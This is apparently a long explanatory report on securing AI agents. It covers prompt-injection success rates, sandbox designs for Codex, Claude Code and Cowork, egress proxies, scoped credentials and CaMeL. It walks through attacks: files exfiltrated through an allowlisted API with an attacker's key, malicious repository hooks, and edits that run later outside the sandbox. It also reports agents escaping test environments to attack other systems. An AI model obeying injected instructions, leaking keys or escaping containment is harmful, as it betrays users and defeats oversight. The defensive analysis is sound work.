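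The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When the researchers shared it on Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Defences that usually work and limits that always apply

Training, written instructions and classifiers (smaller models that look for attacks) change how likely a model is to do something harmful. Developers measure these defenses by how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

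These two figures don't fit together in the obvious way. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

```
1 − 0.999^100  =  9.5%
```

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that, not worse. Part of the gap may be rounding, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. A more general explanation is that successes cluster in certain situations. Suppose 7 of every 100 test situations are vulnerable, attacks on those work one time in 70, and attacks on the other 93 never work. The average success rate on one attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each situation, the attacker has succeeded in about 76% of the vulnerable ones, or 5.3% of the total.

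Figures for other models point the same way:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (newer test) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer test) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5, whose figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Because the test changed, these figures don't show that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.7. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what the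 old test could measure, and the new one uses 1,130 attacks in 28 situations. On the new test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these comparisons itself, though TechFeed reports that Gray Swan and two government institutes helped develop the test.

If successful attacks cluster in certain situations, the average success rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one agent, which may be in a situation where attacks never work or one where they work easily. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

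Success rates for prompt injection have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Real attackers choose their methods after studying the defence, and they can reach many agents at once. If 100,000 agents read the same hostile page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, about 100 will obey.

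An enforced limit, such as a firewall rule that blocks an address, stops the millionth request as reliably as the first, however persuasive the text that led to it. But if a bug or a careless policy leaves a gap, an attacker who knows about it can usually get through every time until somebody fixes it. Operators can look for such gaps by reading the policy and testing the boundary, but they have no comparable way to read a model's weights and find the sentences that will mislead it.

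A classifier can also prevent an agent from stopping an attack. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code that he said worked 80% of the time, despite a classifier that reviews Claude's commands. Willison recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

### How far operating-system principles go

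Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need the protections that operating systems acquired decades ago. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, tools are system calls, and the harness is the kernel, which must enforce its policy even when an attacker controls the model. They think models are unlikely to become fully resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future.

Pirch and colleagues' study of four agents supports this argument in practice. In all four, the code that checks file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so taking over one can mean taking over the other. Anderson's panel would have recognised this problem in 1972. The familiar remedy is to put the check in a separate process with its own rights. IronClaw runs some tools in WebAssembly, but not those it reaches through MCP servers. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox,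 which avoids most such gaps. The study left out coding agents because the makers of those agents control the environment more tightly, so the findings may not apply to Codex or Claude Code.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the kernel should refuse. A traditional kernel protects users from one another but lets each of them delete their own files. An agent works on its user's files and accounts, and often has good reason to change them. A rule against deleting files would stop a hijacked agent from destroying a project, but it would also prevent a properly working agent from removing files the project no longer needs.

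An agent can do harm without breaking the sandbox's rules. In OpenAI's example, an agent with permission to write in the project folder could add malicious code to a formatting tool stored there. If the user's editor runs that tool on every save, the code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. NVIDIA's security team recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, which would prevent this attack. But the agent could also put a subtle flaw in the product the user is building, and no sandbox could distinguish that from the edits the user wanted. OpenAI relies on training to guide how the agent uses its access.

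Jing and colleagues propose a more precise standard, in which every connection between parts of an agent system has a contract stating how far to trust the information that crosses it and what authority that information carries. A web page can enter the model's context without breaking the contract, but the agent breaks it by treating the page as an instruction. This makes it easier to locate a failure. But somebody still has to write the contracts, and according to the survey, researchers lack settled definitions of trust, authority and privilege for a whole agent workflow.

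The same disagreement appears in the debate about the incidents of 2026, in which agents got out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that security practitioners mostly blamed missing precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as models pursuing goals nobody had given them. The essay argues that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem.

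The pasted prompt supports Anthropic's advice to limit the environment first and steer the model second, at least for harms that a policy can describe. A firewall can enforce a rule like "Never send anything to an unknown address" regardless of why the agent is trying to connect. But whether a permitted email to a colleague should include a particular paragraph depends on what the user meant, so the user must rely on the model's judgement or read the email before it is sent.

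## How are coding agents sandboxed in practice?

The makers of coding agents mostly rely on an enforced boundary first and the model's training second, but they put the boundary in different places. It can be a disposable container on the company's servers, a set of restrictions on commands that run on the user's machine, or a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

The choice matters even for a small job. Suppose a developer keeps an invoicing program in a repository, a project folder whose history is recorded by the tool Git. One test fails because a total is a cent too low, and she asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to read the code, edit a file and run the tests. It may also need to download a missing package, and it may save the fix to the project's history as a commit. The folder contains a `.env` file with access keys for a payment service, and the developer's cloud credentials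 are elsewhere in her home directory.

The table gives the defaults that Anthropic and OpenAI described in mid-2026.

| | claude.ai | Codex and Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | a container on Anthropic's servers | the user's machine, under operating-system restrictions | a Linux virtual machine on the user's desktop |
| What they can read | files the user supplies | nearly every file the user can read | the folder the user picks, and a settings folder |
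| What they can change | a copy that lasts one session | the project folder and some temporary folders | the picked folder, unless it is shared read-only |
| What they can contact | whatever Anthropic's network settings allow | nothing, unless the user permits it | a list of permitted addresses |
| Where the harness runs | Anthropic's servers | the user's machine, outside the sandbox | the user's machine, outside the virtual machine |
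| The user's own credentials | stay on the user's machine | on the same disk, and usually readable | in the host's password store, outside the virtual machine |
| What the user must judge | whether the answer is right | each request to go beyond the limits | which folder to share and which services to connect |

### On Anthropic's servers

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs code in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. A developer has to give it a copy of her repository. If the agent deletes that copy, her own folder is unaffected, so Anthropic has no reason to make her approve individual commands. She reads the agent's fix and copies it into her project.

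Code in the container can't read her cloud credentials, but it can read `.env` if she uploads that file with the rest. The tests may also behave differently there because the container doesn't have her database or settings. Anthropic acknowledges that this arrangement limits how useful Claude can be as well as how much damage it can do.

Anthropic has more at stake here than the developer does, because code that escaped the container might reach the company's own systems or another customer's session. Its engineers therefore spent most of their preparation on conventional security work, such as network settings and authentication between internal services. They focused on the parts they had built themselves, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks.

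### On the developer's own machine

Codex and Claude Code work in the developer's actual project folder, so tests run with her tools and settings. Both sandbox the commands that the model writes, but not the harness.

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It read files freely but asked the user for permission before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that uses namespaces to give a program a private view of the file system. Inside this sandbox, commands can read files and write in the project folder, but they can't use the network by default.

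If the tests need a package that the developer hasn't installed, the download fails and the harness asks her for an exception. Anthropic's engineers point out that the harness decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. Installing a package is a risky exception to grant, because many package managers run scripts that the package's author wrote. If the developer lets the installation run outside the sandbox, those scripts can read her credentials and send them over the network.

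### Codex's default policy

Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, the usual mode for local work is `workspace-write`, which lets commands write in the project folder. The usual approval policy is `on-request`, under which Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further. With these settings, the steps of the job turn out as follows:

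| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the code and the test | allowed |
| Edit `invoice.py` | allowed |
| Run the tests | allowed, though tests that use the network fail |
| Download a package | blocked, so Codex asks |
| Commit the fix | blocked, so Codex asks |
| Read `.env` or the cloud credentials | allowed |

Codex blocks the commit because it makes the `.git` folder read-only, even though the rest of the project is writable. Git stores the project's history in that folder, along with scripts called hooks, which it runs automatically during events such as a commit. An agent that could write a hook could have its own code run the next time the developer used Git in an ordinary terminal. Codex also makes its own settings folder, `.codex`, read-only, so that a hijacked agent can't change the settings for its next session. Protecting `.git` is inconvenient because coding agents routinely need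 to commit finished fixes.

Users can also turn the sandbox off with the `danger-full-access` mode. If they also set the approval policy to `never`, the agent runs with all of the user's permissions without asking for approval.

For people who want tighter limits, OpenAI has been testing named policies called permission profiles. In mid-2026 they were still in beta, and Codex used the older settings unless somebody selected a profile. Following the examples in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the developer could write a profile for the invoicing project like this:

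```
default_permissions = "fix-test"

[permissions.fix-test]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The `extends` line starts from the built-in profile, which allows writing in the project but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. A profile written from scratch doesn't inherit those protections. The next block denies access to the whole disk, then makes the system folders that common tools need readable. The last line hides files whose names end in `.env`. More specific rules override broader ones, so the project stays accessible despite the rule denying access to the whole disk.

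The number 3 is how many levels of folders Codex searches for matching files. The developer has to set it on Linux and Windows, where Codex does the search before the sandbox starts. A key file more than three levels down would presumably stay readable. The profile applies only to commands that Codex runs locally. MCP servers and tools that operate a browser have their own controls.

### Enforcement on macOS and Linux

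On a Mac, Codex generates a Seatbelt profile from the chosen policy and starts each command under it. Every program the command starts inherits the limits, including Git, the package manager and the test runner. If Seatbelt can't enforce the policy, Codex doesn't run the command.

In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). By mid-2026 it used bubblewrap with seccomp and kept Landlock as a fallback. The protected folders may be part of the reason for the change. A Landlock rule permits access to everything beneath a directory, so it is awkward to make the project writable but keep `.git` inside it read-only. Bubblewrap can mount the project as writable, then mount `.git` over it as read-only. When the fallback can't enforce such a split, Codex rejects the policy.

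Bubblewrap usually needs permission to create user namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict for ordinary programs. Codex warns at start-up if it can't create one, and OpenAI's instructions include a command that lifts one such restriction. The command applies to the whole machine, so a developer who runs it to confine the agent also gives every other program access to kernel code that has had a series of flaws.

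### The Windows design

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users either approved nearly every command, including reads, or gave Codex full access. His team rejected AppContainer, Windows Sandbox and integrity levels, a Windows feature that stops less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files. With integrity levels, Codex would have had to mark the developer's project as less trusted, which would have let any other program at that level write there too.

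The team's first working version was meant to run without an administrator's permission. It relied on security identifiers, the internal identities that Windows uses in its permission lists. Such an identity doesn't have to belong to a real person, so Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and used it in three steps:

1. Codex gave `sandbox-write` permission to change files in the project folder and in any other folder the user had listed.
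2. It expressly denied `sandbox-write` permission to change `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.
3. It started each command with a write-restricted token, a kind of restricted token that applies the second permission check only to writes. The token's extra list included `sandbox-write`.

A write has to pass both checks:

| Attempted write | Developer's account | `sandbox-write` | Result |
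|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | permitted | permitted | succeeds |
| a tax return in another folder | permitted | no permission | fails |
| `.git/config` | permitted | expressly denied | fails |

Only the first check applies to reads, so the commands could read whatever the developer could. The extra list also included Everyone, a Windows group that covers all accounts, so sandboxed commands could still write to any folder that Everyone was allowed to change.

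These tokens can't restrict network access. Besides the advisory settings for web traffic, the first version used fake copies of two remote-access programs, SSH and SCP, placed so that Windows would find them before the real ones. These measures kept Git and most package installers off the network, but a program that opened its own network connection could bypass both. Wiesen and his team therefore looked for a limit that Windows itself would enforce.

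Windows Firewall could block connections properly, but no available rule could target only the sandboxed code. A rule can apply to a user account or to a program, but it can't refer to an identity such as `sandbox-write` on a token's extra list. A rule for the developer's account would have cut off her browser as well. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked the Python programs she ran herself. Blocking particular ports would have affected her other programs too, because they use the same ones.

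The team therefore had Codex run the commands under separate user accounts. Setting these up requires an administrator's permission once. Codex creates two accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the first. Codex encrypts the passwords for both accounts and stores them where neither account can read them.

A program can't simply start another program with a restricted token for a different account, so Codex does it through an intermediate program:

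```
codex.exe                      runs as the developer
  codex-command-runner.exe     runs as CodexSandboxOffline,
                               makes a restricted copy of its own token
    python -m pytest           runs as CodexSandboxOffline
                               with the restricted token
```

Windows doesn't let one user read another's home folder, so running sandboxed commands under the new accounts unintentionally cut them off from most of the developer's files. This was much closer to least privilege, but it would have broken ordinary work, because tools and settings are often stored in home folders. OpenAI's set-up program therefore gives the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's home folder and the main system and program folders. It does this in the background because changing all those permissions is slow.

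The first version remains as a fallback, with the same weak network limits. Two people running Codex with its Windows sandbox may therefore have quite different protection, depending on whether an administrator approved the full set-up.

### In a virtual machine on the desktop

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers, most of whom don't read shell commands. A developer can probably tell what this one does:

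```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

Anthropic's engineers thought it unreasonable to ask an accountant to approve a command such as one that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. For Cowork, they therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, using Apple's virtualization software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows.

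If the developer used Cowork for the failing test, she would pick the repository as the shared folder. The agent could then read the repository's `.env` file, but not the cloud credentials in her home directory. Cowork keeps its own credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited, per-session token, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out elsewhere.

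Users can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. The last mode suits a folder of irreplaceable documents, though the agent can still overwrite their contents. Like a browser's broker, the software must resolve any links in a path before checking it. Otherwise, a link inside the shared folder can lead the agent to a file outside it.

In the first version of Cowork, the harness ran inside the virtual machine too. No program outside had the authority to run a command without the sandbox, so neither a tired user nor a hijacked agent could get an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the harness to the host and left only the commands inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to work with databases and other programs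 on the host.

Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. That is reasonable for the commands, but the harness processes text that an attacker may have written, and a flaw in it now exposes the user's machine instead of a virtual one. The same is true of the MCP servers, which Anthropic treats as ordinary software that the user has chosen to install.

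Companies also found that the virtual machine blocked their own security monitoring. Many install software on every computer to watch for suspicious behaviour, but that software can detect Cowork only as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it. Administrators can collect logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How users respond to permission prompts

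The main alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before every risky step, but few people will check each request properly if they get fifty in an afternoon. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises users to check that the command fits the task and has no unexpected options, that every file is in the right folder even after following links, and that any use of the network or sensitive files is necessary.

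Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company says that what it calls approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless and deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But a user who has approved dozens of requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

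After Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox, Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts. At that rate, a developer who used to get 50 prompts a day would get 8, and those 8 would be more likely to matter because the sandbox already handles routine edits and test runs. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented, and it does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

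In the same data, experienced users let Claude Code proceed without asking for permission roughly twice as often as new users, but they also stopped it more often while it was working. They seem to supervise the agent by watching for signs that it has gone off track. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic has since added auto mode, in which a classifier makes some of the approval decisions. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions went too far, the classifier would miss about 2 of them and block about 4 harmless actions. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

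All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the product and chose what to measure. They are good evidence that frequent prompts are a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

### Secrets that the agent can read

Broad read access is the largest gap in the default policies of Codex and Claude Code. The agent fixing the invoice test doesn't need the developer's cloud credentials, but its commands can read them, as Claude's could in the exercise with the pasted prompt.

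While the network is blocked, a command that reads the credentials can't send them anywhere directly. But it can print them, and the harness then sends the output to the model. It can also copy them into a project file, which the developer may later publish with her code. The protection also weakens if she allows the sandbox to contact even a few addresses.

Agents can also pick up secrets without opening a file. A developer who writes as fingon points out that coding agents run their tools with the environment variables from the user's current shell, so every command receives any access keys stored there. The launcher for the document converter removed nearly all of these variables, which was easy because the converter needed only two. This is harder for a build, which may depend on dozens of variables that nobody has listed.

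The developer can hide `.env` with a profile like the one above, but the simplest fix is to keep real keys out of the project and give the tests keys that work only on fake data.

### Files that run later outside the sandbox

The invoice job carries the same risk as the formatting tool in OpenAI's example. If the agent follows a malicious comment in the repository and adds a few lines to the test setup file, those lines will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer runs the tests from her own terminal.

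For this reason, OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps, package managers' hooks and shell start-up files need particular care. Codex's protected folders cover some of the files that other programs run without asking. The documentation's examples also make the `.devcontainer` folder, which holds the settings editors use to set up a development environment, read-only. Such a list can't be complete, because each programming language has its own build files, each editor has its own settings, and the agent often has to change these to do its job.

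A virtual machine doesn't help much if it shares the project folder, because the files are on the host as soon as the agent writes them. With claude.ai, the developer has to copy the fix over herself, which gives her a chance to read it. In any of the three arrangements, she can compare the new files with the old before running anything. A fix for a one-cent rounding error should be a line or two, so an edit to the test set-up would stand out. If the change is several thousand lines, she is safer running the tests in a sandbox as well.

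### Settings that a project brings with it

An attacker can also use a repository to attack the harness before the agent has done anything. Claude Code lets a project include a settings file with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain points. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Until early 2026, it read the project's settings before it asked. If an attacker put a hook in a repository, it would run on the machine of anyone who downloaded the repository and started Claude Code there, before they could say no.

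Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each case, Claude Code had processed something from the folder before the user had answered, and Anthropic fixed it by moving that step after the answer. Its engineers advise others to treat a project's settings like a request from a stranger on the internet, even though the files are on the user's own disk.

GitLab, a company that hosts code and tools for building it, offers agents under the name GitLab Duo. They can work on a project in automated jobs, called flows, on a machine called a runner. A project can include a script that sets up the runner, but GitLab warns that this script runs outside the sandbox, with access tokens belonging to the person who started the flow. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore act with the rights of every colleague who later starts a flow. GitLab reads the file containing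 the script only from the project's main branch, so if the project requires reviews, other people may get to review a change before it takes effect.

### Sandboxes that start without protection

Since version 18.8, GitLab has run flows in a sandbox built on the open-source software that Anthropic released with Claude Code's sandbox. By default, a flow can write to its working folder and `/tmp`, and it can read everything on the runner except SSH keys. It can connect to the runner, the company's GitLab server and the service that runs the agent.

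GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a page of its documentation from November 2026, lists what the sandbox needs in order to start. The runner's software image must include Anthropic's program, and the job must have permission to create namespaces. Many servers withhold that permission, often to protect themselves from flaws in the kernel. What happens next depends on a setting:

```
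sandbox can start                       the flow runs inside it
sandbox can't start, not required       the flow runs without it,

and a warning appears in the job's log
sandbox can't start, but is required    the job fails
```

Security engineers call the second outcome failing open. GitLab made it the default so that flows keep working on machines that can't support the sandbox. The network rules don't apply then, so the agent can contact any address the runner can reach. GitLab warns that a flow can "run fine and still be unprotected." The job finishes and the test passes, so nobody has a reason to read the log.

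Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults implies that the job should fail if the sandbox doesn't start. GitLab added a setting for this in version 19.6, and individual projects can't override it. But GitLab can only check that a program with the right name is present and works. The check can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own image or set-up script, because either can include the project's own version of that program. A firewall on the runner doesn't have this weakness, since it limits the flow's network access whether or not the sandbox starts.

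In other modes, GitLab's agent runs without such a sandbox. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* says that security then depends mainly on human approval. GitLab's command-line tool can run without a user present, in which case it approves every tool call automatically, so GitLab recommends running it inside a development container.

### Sandboxes from other suppliers

The built-in sandboxes can also be too strict. The developer Fingon uses unusual folders for the files that Go's tools reuse between builds, and found that coding agents' sandboxes often broke and were painful to configure separately for each product. Fingon chose to use nono, an open-source sandbox that works with several agents. Other developers with the same problems may be tempted to turn the sandbox off.

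*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison for the company Kudelski Security, covers four such products: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell. They differ mainly in what separates the agent from the host. Nono and OpenShell restrict the agent with Landlock, so their isolation depends on the host's kernel being secure. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run the agent in a microVM with its own kernel.

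According to NVIDIA, OpenShell adds a seccomp filter and blocks every outgoing connection that the policy doesn't list. The network default matches Codex's, but OpenShell puts the whole agent inside the sandbox, including the harness. Much like the first version of Cowork, this design removes the trusted process that can run a command without limits. It is also closer to the advice of NVIDIA's security team, which recommends putting the developer's editor inside the sandbox as well.

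Docker Sandboxes limits agents to the project folder, so the agent cannot access the cloud credentials in the developer's home directory. INNOQ (2026), a German software consultancy, considers it largely safe to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts inside the sandbox. INNOQ also considers Docker Sandboxes much less work than assembling a similar sandbox from containers, but warns that the product is still changing quickly.

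A stronger boundary doesn't fix permissions that the user has set too broadly. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an agent in a microVM still has every key somebody gave it. Nono's developers have therefore added a feature that gives each tool call its own permissions. The invoice tests could then run without the access needed to download packages.

In November 2026, Willison released three prototypes that let the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi send every command to a separate Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and network addresses (Willison, 2026, *External sandboxes for coding agents*). One prototype uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's containers and one uses QEMU. All three accept the same requests, so a user can switch sandboxes without changing the agent. The harness still runs outside the sandbox with the user's rights, as it does in Codex.

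Independent comparisons are scarce. In September 2026, the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting tried six kinds of attack on four sandboxes, using a test project with a `.env` file full of fake keys. Its *AI Insight #5* reports that none of the sandboxes blocked all six, but that each was better than running the agent without one. The four were Claude Code's own sandbox, nono and two that TNG had developed, so it was partly testing its own work.

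Docker Sandboxes also had a serious flaw, which Docker fixed on 30 November 2026. The product keeps access keys outside the microVM and uses them on the agent's behalf, but it didn't properly enforce which addresses could receive them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party add-on could send a developer's keys to an address she had never approved. This could happen without the agent leaving the virtual machine. Users have to install version 0.55.0 or later and replace any keys that may have leaked.

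## How can tool calls to outside services be contained?

A firewall can block an agent from reaching a mail server, but an agent that answers email needs that access. Suppose the law firm with the confidential contracts gives an agent access to its email, document store and client database. When the agent sends an email or deletes a database row, a program on the firm's computer only writes data to a permitted connection. Another machine then carries out the request, because the credentials are valid.

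The firm therefore needs controls on the requests themselves. These can limit where a request goes, whose credentials it carries, what it asks for, and which data influenced it.

### Egress proxies and allowlists

An egress proxy is a program that relays the sandbox's outgoing traffic. A firewall blocks every other way out, so programs in the sandbox can't bypass the proxy. A program asks the proxy to connect to a host by name. If the name is on its allowlist, the proxy looks up the address and makes the connection. Because the proxy does the lookup, the sandbox doesn't need DNS access, which a program could use to leak data by putting it in the names it looks up.

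Most traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read only the host's name and measure how much data passes. To apply finer rules, an operator can install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. The proxy then decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real server. This lets it distinguish a download from an upload, but it also makes the proxy part of the trusted computing base, with access to every password and document that passes through. Some programs also reject the substitute certificate.

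### Files that left through an allowed address

Claude Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` because the model runs there, so the address was on its allowlist. Anthropic describes an attack that an outside party reported:

1. The attacker got a malicious file into the folder that the user shared with Cowork. It contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
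2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It uploaded them through Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the allowlist, and let the upload through. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine's boundary held throughout. Anthropic's engineers had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now treat each entry as a capability grant, because it gives the agent every function the service offers. For example, an entry for a code-hosting site lets the agent publish code as well as read it.

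Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's own service. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

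The fix depends on knowing which account the traffic should belong to. It would be harder to apply to a public forum, where the attacker can read what the agent posts under the user's own account. For such a service, the proxy also has to restrict functions, for instance by allowing page requests but blocking posts.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

The law firm's agent needs to query the client database, but it doesn't need to know the password. A proxy can add the password after the request has left the sandbox:

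```
request from the agent     GET /clients/17    key: placeholder
check by the proxy         host, method and path are permitted
request to the database    GET /clients/17    key: the firm's real key
```

An agent that never holds a key can't print or email it. But the agent can still use the key through the proxy for as long as it runs, and the proxy becomes a confused deputy if it attaches the key to requests it should refuse. The proxy must also check each request's destination before adding the key. In Docker Sandboxes, the flaw was that this check failed.

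A narrower credential limits the damage when such a check fails. Instead of using the firm's permanent key, the proxy can obtain a token for one task:

```
service     document store
may do      read
object      contract 17
expires     in 10 minutes
```

Few services offer tokens this specific. Many let a customer grant permission to read all documents or none, so the proxy has to enforce any narrower limits. Expiry doesn't prevent fast damage, since a script can delete thousands of records in ten minutes. It helps mainly against theft and against permissions that outlast their purpose. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, describes a system called PORTICO that addresses the second problem by issuing time-limited tokens for each part of a job and revoking them as soon as that part ends. An agent that has finished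 looking up a contract and moved on to reading strangers' emails could then no longer open contracts.

### Where an MCP server runs

A firm that runs an MCP server on its own machine can read the code, pin the version, and put the server in a separate sandbox with access only to the service it connects to. The firm has to trust a server that another company runs, because the server's behaviour can change at any time after the firm has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote servers in its own directory and recommends trying any others on fake data first.

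The server also supplies text that the model reads, including tool descriptions, which the model receives before it calls any tool. Jing and colleagues cite research in which such descriptions influenced which tool a model chose. A hostile server could therefore describe its own tool as the preferred way to send confidential documents. In Claude Code and Cowork, a proxy can have a small model inspect the results of tool calls before the main model receives them. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs afterwards, because the logs record a successful theft only as an authorised request.

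### Rules on arguments and human approval

A rule that permits or forbids a whole tool is often too coarse. If the agent has a tool that runs any database command, permission to use it covers both of these:

```
DELETE FROM reminders WHERE id = 17
DELETE FROM reminders
```

The first deletes one reminder and the second deletes them all. The firm could replace the general tool with `delete_reminder`, which accepts a single number, and have the harness check that the reminder belongs to the lawyer who made the request. A rule for outgoing mail could limit recipients to the client's known addresses and attachments to files in that client's folder.

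Rules for tool calls should list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands that researchers collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the method of evasion. A rule may also need to limit the number of calls. An agent that may spend up to $50 per order could otherwise place two orders of $49.

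The harness can ask a person to approve actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a contract to an outsider. The request should show the actual recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring but false summary. Approval works better when it is rare, since a lawyer who has to confirm every database query would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

None of these controls checks why the agent chose a recipient. If a client's folder lists two people, and a hostile document causes the agent to send the contract to the wrong one, the call passes every rule above.

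### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, records where each argument came from. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent into two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to send Dana, a client, the contract she requested in today's meeting:

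1. The first model, the planner, receives the lawyer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It doesn't receive the meeting notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planner doesn't see the results.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
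4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and then allows or refuses the call.

The program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
name     = ask_second_model("Which contract does Dana want?", notes)
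address  = ask_second_model("What is Dana's email address?", notes)
contract = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward every contract to an outside address. The planner never reads that line, and no step in its program forwards anything else, so the attack fails.

A subtler attacker writes that Dana has a new email address. The program stays the same, but `address` now contains the attacker's address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the policy function can, because the record attached to `contract` lists who may read it, and the attacker isn't listed. HiStar and Flume applied the same idea to whole processes, whereas CaMeL applies it to individual values.

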